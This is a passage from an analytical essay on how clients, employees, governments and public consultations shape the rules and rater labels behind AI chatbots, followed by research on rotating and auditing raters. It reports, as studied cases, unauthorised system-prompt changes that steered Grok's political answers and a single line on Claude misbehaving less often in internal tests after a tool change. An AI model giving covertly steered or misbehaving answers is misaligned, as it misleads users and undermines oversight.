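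For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly shaped how workers interpreted images. Clients imposed the categories, and nearly everyone treated them as a technical matter. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients connected with three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. The instructions reflected the clients' view of the world, and workers who badly needed the income obeyed them.

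Fieldwork like this can show how clients exert control, but not how different the labels would have been under other instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator*, a 2022 study by Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, comes closer to showing that. It examined 14 language-task datasets whose examples were written by crowdworkers who had first read samples. Patterns in the samples often reappeared in what the workers wrote. Models trained on this data had trouble with examples that lacked those patterns, so their scores overstated their ability. Some of the personal habits that Geva and colleagues found in crowdworkers' questions may therefore have come from the people who wrote the instructions.

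Suppose a developer's instruction sheet for the PSA question includes one sample answer, which urges the man to book the test. All twelve urologists may favour testing slightly more after reading it. Hiring more raters would not remove this effect, just as it would not remove the effect of a shared trainer.

However, instructions leave raters some freedom. OpenAI's early contractors followed the same instructions and still disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons. A developer should look at its raters to explain inconsistent labels, but should start with its own instruction sheet if the labels all lean the same way.

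Client control is not a fault in itself. Coyne points out that if raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, designers have no reason to defer to a rater who they think got a case wrong. A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" makes that role clear. Client control becomes the responsibility laundering described earlier when a developer trains raters to give the company's answer and then presents their labels as public opinion.

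### The changes to Grok's instructions

The best-documented cases of political steering at an AI company involved the system prompt rather than preference labels. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. A new one takes effect at once, without retraining, so one employee can change what millions of people read.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had reversed it.

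In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change violated company policy. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

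In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code outside the underlying language model. The update had added instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

The instructions, the behaviour and the company's admissions are on record. xAI has not publicly named the person behind the May change or explained their motive. Critics suspected that xAI's leadership had directed it, because Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but they inferred this from a shared opinion. xAI's controls were weak, since by its own account an employee bypassed approval in February and somebody did so again in May.

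Evidence about xAI's raters is thinner. In February 2025, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and interviews with workers, that xAI had told the staff who train Grok to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Some workers believed the training favoured right-wing views. There is reasonably good evidence that the guidance existed, but the claim about its effect is based on the workers' impressions. xAI says publicly that it wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", which doesn't directly address the allegation, since a company could sincerely regard such guidance as correcting bias.

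New York Times reporters later put political survey questions to successive versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The mixed result is consistent with the company adjusting its chatbot often and imprecisely. The test compared prompts and versions, so it can't isolate any effect of the raters.

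OpenAI's public specification commits the company never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also commits OpenAI to training for users' benefit and not for revenue. An outsider who found a secret instruction to favour an advertiser could therefore show that it violated the stated purpose, which is usually the hardest part of proving capture. But such promises are of little use unless somebody can see the instructions, so a developer would ideally also publish its prompts, as xAI has decided to do.

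### Meta's adviser and other political pressure

In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked Starbuck to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Joel Kaplan, a Meta executive, apologised publicly. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said that Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias since it began talking to Starbuck.

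The lawsuit, the settlement and the appointment are documented. Critics alleged that Meta had given a political campaigner influence over its models to end a lawsuit and please the Trump administration. The joint statement describes the arrangement as a way to make the chatbot more accurate. No public evidence shows that Starbuck changed a particular rule, rater instruction or answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April, it had said that leading language models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove that bias, so it might have made the same changes without an adviser. By the test set out earlier, the case has an interest and a possible means of influence but no demonstrated change in the result.

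Google faced the opposite accusation in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and conservative critics alleged that the company had put ideology before accuracy. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The faulty images and the deliberate tuning are documented, but there is no public evidence that a faction imposed the tuning against the company's wishes. Google appears to have chosen the policy and then applied it badly.

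Governments can apply pressure more openly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Guidance issued that December gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A published purchasing rule is not capture, and a later government could write one that leans the other way. Capture could follow if a developer rewrote its rater instructions to win the contracts while telling the public that nothing had changed. To detect this, outsiders would need to see the instructions from before and after.

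### Rules drafted from public votes

If companies, owners and governments can all skew the rules an AI follows, one remedy is to ask the public what those rules should be. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. At the time, Claude relied on a constitution assembled by Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic acknowledged the "outsized role" this gave developers in selecting a model's values.

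The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and region. They screened for some familiarity with AI, because people without it had tended to write off-topic suggestions in trial runs. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows short statements to vote on and lets users add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes per person.

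Polis sorts people into groups whose members tend to vote alike, and here it found two. The organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. The usual measure of this multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other. Suppose 95 per cent of a group of 700 and 20 per cent of a group of 300 agree with statement A, while 70 per cent of each group agree with statement B. A has more supporters, 725 against 700, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while B scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

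Like the formula behind Community Notes, this stops the larger group from imposing its views. It also removes the subjects people disagree on most. One rejected statement would have put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and another individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Without either statement, the model still has to answer questions on which the two values conflict, and its answers depend on whatever else the developer put into training.

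Researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two responses, the format Anthropic's training method required. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It placed more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with the largest differences for disability and physical appearance. The two models reflected similar political opinions.

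The experiment showed that a developer can train a competent model on rules drafted this way, which had been uncertain. It is weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because it compared only one pair of models, and their constitutions differed in wording and emphasis as well as authorship. Employees might have got the same improvement by writing more positive rules about accessibility.

The direct effect on Claude was small. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution because of the research. It did not replace its own constitution with the public's, and in 2026 it adopted the much longer document that Askell and colleagues wrote.

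### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that early findings led to some changes, but acknowledges that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more ambitious exercise that followed in August 2025.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, about eight times its share of the world's population. Everybody had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, gave their reasons, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

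OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the specification, which participants did not read, and compared the two sets of rankings. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

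The 80 per cent figure doesn't show how much the specification contributed to the agreement. The ranker had earlier learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI accepts that this probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules. It might have agreed with participants nearly as often without ever seeing the specification. Running it again without the text, or with a rival company's text, would show how much of the agreement depends on the specification. The average also combines questions on which nearly any rules would give the same ranking with the few on which the choice of rules matters.

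OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't keep reading this closely as the number of participants grows, and relying on one researcher's reading brings back the problem of a small group. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them as their own views.

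OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the specification already intended, from changes of principle. It was less willing to change rules that users and outside developers cannot override.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not adopting the results automatically. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might approve a persuasive political message without considering the effect of sending tailored versions to millions of voters, or approve erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI therefore wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making consequential changes. But a company could give the same explanation for refusing a change that would merely cost it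 money. OpenAI reduced this problem by releasing the participants' responses, which let outsiders derive their own proposals and compare them with the company's.

### Who kept control

Anthropic's participants had more influence over the agenda than OpenAI's, because they could write statements for others to vote on. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the four answers, so its participants could do little to raise a subject it had left out. In both exercises, researchers working for or with the company turned the responses into rules, and the company decided what to do with them.

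Anthropic's latest consultation gives outsiders even less formal power. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution and other work. One discussion, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though pausing to use the tool may have helped as much as the reminder. Talking to people outside the field had a real benefit here, but Anthropic remains free to ignore their advice.

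The religious emphasis has also drawn criticism from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who told Scientific American that religious language around AI could encourage a tribal mentality and give leaders more leverage over their followers. Anthropic says it is not aligning Claude with any one tradition, and that it plans to consult lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

In Coyne's terms, all of these exercises treat the public as a source of evidence. Participants would have authority only if a representative group gave the developer reasons to act even when the developer disagreed, and if the developer accepted this in advance, which neither company has done.

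Carlsmith doubts that a focus group should have such authority and would rather rely on elected governments, whose procedures have been tested for much longer. Carlsmith adds that even American democracy could not speak for everyone affected, since people all over the world use these models. The objection to focus groups has some force against letting 1,000 survey participants rewrite a rule about biological weapons, but much less against letting them make smaller decisions that no legislature will debate, such as how strongly a chatbot should recommend a PSA test.

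OpenAI's specification separates hard rules from defaults, which users can override. A developer could let a randomly chosen panel decide a few of those defaults, promise beforehand to adopt the result, and publish any case in which it broke that promise. Before voting, panel members could hear from doctors and from men who regretted having the test or not having it. The developer would still choose which defaults to hand over, but it could no longer discard an answer it disliked.

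## Trials of rotation and term limits

A panel of outsiders can become as entrenched as the employees it replaced if its members never leave. The usual remedy is rotation, the planned replacement or reassignment of the people who judge. Rotation has three possible benefits, and each needs separate evidence.

Rotation may break side deals between raters and reviewers, like those in Tirole's model. It may also expose problems a predecessor hid, such as a faulty rubric criterion, and the prospect of exposure may make the predecessor admit them sooner. Finally, it may bring in different judgments, because a new set of doctors might weigh the harms of surgery differently even if the old set was honest. For ordinary AI raters, this last benefit probably matters most but has the least direct evidence.

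### Bribery between strangers

In 1998 the German federal government told its agencies to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. It's hard to tell whether such a policy works, because corruption is secret and governments tend to act just after a scandal, when everyone is being careful anyway. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), a working paper that led to *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), therefore tested the idea in a laboratory.

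Students played in pairs, one as a firm and one as an official. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a harmful one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other players. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

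Suppose the firm pays 6 talers. If the official returns the favour, both finish the round with 48, which is more than 36. But once the official has taken the money, the honest option pays better, leaving the official with 54 and the firm with 28. That betrayal would probably end the bribes in a lasting pair, but an official paired with a stranger loses nothing by it.

Abbink gave 27 firms a randomly chosen official in every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. The average bribe offered fell 44 per cent, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Officials chose the harmful option in 14 per cent of rounds, down from 43 per cent. Part of that fall came from officials who accepted bribes and did nothing in return.

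The fixed pairs had played in separate sessions, so this wasn't a properly randomised trial, but slight differences between the groups of students are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A bigger limitation is that changing partners every round is far more drastic than moving an official every few years. The players also had no expertise to lose, and Abbink stresses that the experiment did not measure the drawbacks of rotation.

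Later experiments found that rotation reduced corruption among officials, but their results for firms were mixed. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when they faced strangers. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

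An AI developer could copy this treatment without moving anybody to a new job. If software sends each batch of labels to a randomly chosen reviewer and hides the rater's name, the two can't easily trade favours. This wouldn't prevent a deal between the developer and the agency that supplies the raters, because both would remain even if every rater were replaced.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

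The best evidence that rotation reveals hidden bad news comes from a study of a large multinational bank's Argentine business, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010). The bank recommended that no loan officer handle the same firm for more than three years. Officers recommended how much to lend and rated each firm's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who downgraded a firm was partly admitting to having made a bad loan.

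The researchers' 2008 draft, which covers 1,248 firms and 100 officers, reports that ratings became more optimistic and less informative during the first two years of a relationship. Firms rated 2 at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of the third year, when a handover was imminent, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1.

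Hertzberg and colleagues relied on the date set by the three-year rule rather than the date a firm actually changed officers, because the bank often moved firms in default to specialists, which would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The same increase in candour appeared in relationships that happened to continue beyond the third year, so the prospect of a handover was enough to produce it. Ratings from a computer program that officers couldn't adjust showed no such pattern.

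The officers had good reason to worry about what a successor might report. Those who downgraded a firm themselves in the third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer firms, but when a successor revealed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported it within six months of taking over suffered no harm.

The paper explains this with a model of reputation, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose half of a bank's officers are good and half are poor. A good officer's loans turn out well 80 per cent of the time, and a poor officer's 20 per cent. A good officer spots the trouble in a bad loan 75 per cent of the time, and a poor one 25 per cent. If an officer reports a bad loan, the bank should conclude that there is a 43 per cent chance the officer is good, because making a bad loan suggests a poor officer but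 noticing the problem suggests a good one. If nobody else will examine the loan, silence leaves the bank's estimate at about 50 per cent, so the officer protects their reputation by hiding the problem.

Now suppose a successor will take over and has an even chance of noticing the problem. The bank's estimate of the first officer drops to 8 per cent if the successor exposes it and rises to 62 per cent if the successor finds nothing. An officer who stays silent can therefore expect an estimate of 35 per cent on average, and does better by confessing.

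This mechanism applies to people who have a stake in their earlier judgments. A rubric author might hide that a criterion rewards long-winded answers, and a red-teamer might not want to admit that a fix they approved had failed. A rater who picks the better of two answers usually has much less to hide.

Rotation also works only if people have careers to protect. All but one of the loan officers still worked for the bank at the end of the seven-year sample, and rotation did not affect the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled. A contractor who will leave the agency next week has little reason to worry about what a successor finds.

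### When nobody can tell whose fault it was

Rotation can also reduce effort. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) uses loan records to study loans that pass from one officer to another. It distinguishes hard information, which the bank can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression that a borrower is honest. If a shared loan goes bad and the evidence about it is soft, the bank can't tell which officer to blame. Both officers then have less reason to work hard on it, which can hurt performance.

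The two banking studies are compatible. The officers in Argentina gave a dated rating every month, which the bank could later compare with what happened to the firm. But a red-teamer who has spent three weeks on a promising attack may be able to hand over only a sense of which wordings nearly worked. If the next tester finds nothing, the developer won't know whether the idea was poor, the notes were poor or that tester gave up early.

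### What auditing can and cannot settle

Researchers have studied rotation most among financial auditors, who are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Since 2016 the European Union has also required listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

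Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied compulsory changes of partner in China. They counted audit adjustments, which are corrections that an auditor gets a company to make before it publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rise before the handover resembles the loan officers' greater candour before theirs. The rise afterwards may have occurred because new partners noticed problems their predecessors had missed, or because they had no reason to defend old decisions. Adjustment counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

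A decline in the quality of the companies' draft accounts seems a less likely explanation for the additional adjustments, because the rule fixed the timing of the change and companies have no obvious reason to prepare worse drafts in exactly those two years.

The benefit of rotation seems to depend on the setting. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, examined 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a mandatory change of audit partner, most clearly in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated the audit market. Perhaps partners who already fear legal action hide fewer problems, which leaves less for rotation to correct.

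Changing the whole firm is riskier because the new auditors have to learn the business from scratch. *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) found that, among American companies that went bankrupt, auditors in their early years with a client were more likely to have given no warning. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no increase when the relationship was long.

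Most of those companies had changed auditors by choice, so the new auditors' inexperience may not explain the failures. Shaky companies may change more often, either because they want a more lenient auditor or because a cautious one has dropped them. Suppose 900 sound companies change auditor every ten years and 100 shaky ones every two. In any year, 90 sound companies and 50 shaky ones have a new auditor, so 36 per cent of new clients are shaky, compared with 10 per cent of all companies. New auditors would then have more failures among their clients even if they were as careful as other auditors.

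The same problem would affect a developer that compared its long-serving raters with its recent ones. Agencies keep people whose work they like, and bored or careless raters leave. The long-serving raters might therefore look better only because the others had left, and more consistent because the agency had kept those who agreed with it.

Compulsory changes largely avoid this bias, and the Chinese evidence favours changing the partner. Changing the partner loses less knowledge than changing the firm, because the files, the procedures and most of the junior staff remain. The closest equivalent in AI would be to replace some of the physicians on a rubric panel and keep its records, rather than switch agencies.

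### Factory inspectors who come back

Inspecting a factory is more like AI rating than lending is, because an inspector mainly notices faults and decides whether to record them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. A private company did the inspections to check working conditions for multinational buyers.

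Short and colleagues found that teams that included someone from a previous inspection of the same factory reported 4 per cent fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5. They compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many inspections it had already had, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the difference. The inspection company said it assigned inspectors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that returning inspectors got easier visits.

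It is less clear why the inspectors reported fewer violations. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or kept looking where they had found problems before. They may also have learned which apparent violations were harmless, which would make the lower count more accurate. The study counts only the violations that inspectors recorded and has no independent record of conditions in the factory.

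The gain from a newcomer can also easily be lost if the newcomer has less training or experience. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses were associated with about the same increase as keeping a previous inspector off the team. More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each additional amount of experience added less. A company that wants a new inspector at a factory would therefore do better to swap two experienced inspectors between factories than to replace one with a beginner.

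The team's make-up made a slightly bigger difference than its familiarity with the site. Mixed-gender teams reported 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams. This is some support for using rotation to bring in different people, not just people new to the site, though the study can't show whether mixed teams noticed more violations or were more willing to record them.

### Limits on moderators and administrators

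Reddit, a site of volunteer-run communities, has capped how many large communities one person can moderate instead of limiting how long they serve. Its announcement, which a user called Otter copied to another forum, set a maximum of five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors each, starting in late March 2026. Reddit said that the rule affected fewer than 0.1 per cent of active moderators. *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* (Harding, 2025) cites a figure of 60,000 daily active moderators in December 2023 and gives 0.1 per cent of that as 600 people, but the correct number is 60.

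Reddit justified the limit by arguing that "distinct communities require distinct leaders", in a post that *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* attributes to its chief executive. Moderators over the limit could ask for an exemption or become advisers, who can see a community's moderation work but not take part in it. Reddit planned to remove the rest from the communities where they were least active until they were within the limit.

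Moderators told Harding that Reddit would lose volunteers with rare skills, and one warned that many communities would lose minority representation. Another saw the rule partly as punishment for the protests of 2023, when moderators closed their communities over new charges and Reddit removed some of those moderators. The same critic accepted that a few people had held posts in hundreds of communities, done nothing there and acted superior to everyone else. Reddit denied that it was judging particular moderators.

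The cap should spread power across more people, but it doesn't make anyone leave the communities they care about most. Someone who has run one large forum for fifteen years can keep running it. Removing people from their least active positions first loses little expertise but, for the same reason, leaves the most entrenched positions alone. There seem to be no published measurements of whether moderation has since become better, worse or more varied.

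In 2024, English Wikipedia introduced a recall process for administrators, who otherwise keep their powers indefinitely if they stay active. If 25 established editors sign a petition within a month, the administrator has to win a new vote to stay. This takes about 60 per cent support, somewhat less than a first appointment. Late that year, one of the first administrators to face a recall lost the new vote, and others have since given up the role without standing again.

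The process can therefore remove people, which Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for during its capture. But it affects only administrators who annoy enough editors, and those who take on the most bitter disputes will annoy more people than those who avoid them. Nobody appears to have measured whether the remaining administrators now behave better or just avoid difficult cases. A recall vote would also do little against a faction that controlled the voters, as the Croatian group did with its fake accounts.

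### Designing rotation for a pool of AI raters

No AI developer appears to have published a trial of rotation. Some have compared one group of raters with another, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but these comparisons don't show what happens when a developer replaces raters on a schedule. A developer that wanted to try rotation would first have to decide how many raters should leave at once.

In a pool of twelve where each member serves for a year and needs two months to learn the job, learners do a sixth of the work on average under any rotation schedule. The schedule determines how many members are learning at the same time and how well the developer can compare newcomers with existing members.

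| Newcomers | Most raters learning at once | Smallest difference the developer could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every month | 2 of 12 | 1.04 points |
| 4 every four months | 4 of 12 | 0.58 points |
| 6 every six months | 6 of 12 | 0.50 points |
| 12 every year | 12 of 12 | 0.41 points |

The last column assumes, as in the earlier sampling example, that a typical rater's scores differ from the average doctor's by half a point. It also assumes that the newcomers and the existing twelve judge the same answers, and enough of them for label noise to average out. With *n* newcomers, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(1/*n* + 1/12), and a difference counts as detectable when it is at least twice that.

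Replacing one person a month makes it easiest to keep the work going but gives the poorest comparison. It also puts each newcomer among eleven veterans, much like the laboratory groups that passed on their habits. Replacing all twelve at once leaves nobody to explain the job. Replacing four or six at a time looks like a reasonable compromise, though with a pool this small the developer could still detect only a large difference. With 100 newcomers and 100 existing raters, it could detect a difference of about 0.14 points.

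Departing raters should not choose their successors or write the test that admits them. In the earlier calculation about urologists, an admission test based on agreement preserved nearly all of the founders' lean even after every member had been replaced. The developer could instead test applicants on medical facts and choose at random from those who pass. It should also rotate the people who write the tests and settle disputes, since they are better placed than ordinary raters to entrench themselves.

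Some overlap between veterans and newcomers is needed to preserve skill, but newcomers could first judge a set of answers alone, so that the developer has a record of their views before anyone influences them. Veterans could then explain the software, the medical background and the mistakes that beginners make. Some veterans could stay on as non-voting advisers, as on Reddit. Jobs that span the handover need a dated note of who tried what, or the developer will have the problem of blame that Bhowal and colleagues describe.

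Both groups should judge a random sample of the veterans' recent work, drawn by an outsider so that nobody can leave out the embarrassing cases. They should also judge disputed answers, where a change of raters is most likely to matter, and some answers that the veterans judged when they first joined. Without those older answers, the developer couldn't tell whether the veterans' judgments had changed over time or had always differed from the newcomers'.

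The loan officers became candid only as the handover approached, which suggests telling raters that their work will be compared with their successors' but not when. Penalizing raters makes sense for a wrong drug dose, but not for disagreement about whether a healthy man of 58 should have had a PSA test. A default eventually shows which loan officer was right, but nothing comparable settles the PSA question. If raters lost work whenever their successors disagreed with them on such a question, they would try to guess their successors' opinions, and the developer would lose useful information about what doctors think.

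Raters who are rotated off a project should also be guaranteed work on another. People who expect to lose their income have little reason to train a replacement, and a manager could use the timetable to get rid of anyone awkward, as one moderator suspected Reddit of doing. The guarantee would avoid much of this. It would also give raters future work to protect, and similar prospects made the loan officers care about being found out.

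A developer with twenty specialist panels could test rotation by applying it to ten of them, chosen at random, and leaving the other ten unchanged. After a year, doctors who had served on none of the panels could judge a sample of answers from all twenty without knowing which panels had rotated. The developer could then compare the two groups on how far their panels leaned and how many plain medical errors they made, since rotation might well reduce lean but increase errors.

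## Trials of audits, and how AI raters are checked

Under a rotation rule in the Indian state of Gujarat, no firm could audit the same plant's pollution more than three years in a row, yet auditors still routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. The evidence is unusually strong because the researchers picked the plants at random and had engineers measure the pollution independently.

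### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose certification, but the regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

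The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned auditors at random to 233 of them and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

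Checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If each false reading has a 20 per cent chance of being back-checked, an auditor who files ten has only an 11 per cent chance that none will be checked.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'.

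Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported a share of legal readings 29 percentage points higher than the colleges did. The reform cut this gap to about 5 points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a legal level at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. A developer that replaces a careless labelling agency but keeps the same payment arrangements may therefore get equally careless work from the next one.

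About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also influenced the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. So the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

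The plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Honest reports about an AI developer's raters would achieve much less if nobody could make the developer act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show which ones were necessary. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the bonus began at the same time for every reformed plant.

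### Four checks on AI raters

A back-checker in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney, but AI developers have no instrument for measuring whether an answer about PSA tests is balanced. They have to compare a rater's judgments with other people's, which they can do in four main ways.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | Carelessness and factual mistakes | Errors or opinions in the answer key |
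| Agreement with colleagues | Raters who are guessing | A lean that most of the pool shares |
| Relabelling by a second pool | A lean peculiar to the first pool | A lean that both pools share |
| Tests with unseen raters | A model that has learned particular raters' habits | A lean common to the seen and unseen raters |

A developer using **known answers** mixes questions it has already answered into a rater's normal work. This costs little because the developer can test thousands of people with one answer key. But raters who learn to recognise the test items can take care over those and rush the rest. A back-check avoids this problem by sampling ordinary work after the rater has finished it.

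**Agreement with colleagues** can be measured without an answer key, but it penalises people for being in a minority. If ten members of a panel of twelve favour urging the PSA test, each of the ten agrees with nine of their eleven colleagues and scores 82 per cent on that question. The other two each agree with only one colleague and score 9 per cent, even if all twelve thought equally hard.

**Relabelling by a second pool** is the closest equivalent to the Gujarat back-checks. The second pool should come from a different agency and shouldn't see the first pool's labels. Any two groups will disagree on some items by chance, as the comparisons of experts and crowdworkers showed. The developer should therefore have a third group, recruited the same way as the first, judge the same items. If the second pool differs from the first much more than the third does, the first pool probably has its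 own slant, though this doesn't show which pool is right.

A **test with unseen raters** checks whether a reward model can predict the choices of people whose labels it never trained on. All the contractors in OpenAI's test for InstructGPT had passed the same entry test. Including applicants who had failed it would reveal more. If the model predicted their choices much less accurately, the entry test might have selected people for their opinions. But the failed applicants might just be careless, so the developer would need to compare both groups' answers on matters of fact.

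### When the incumbents write the answer key

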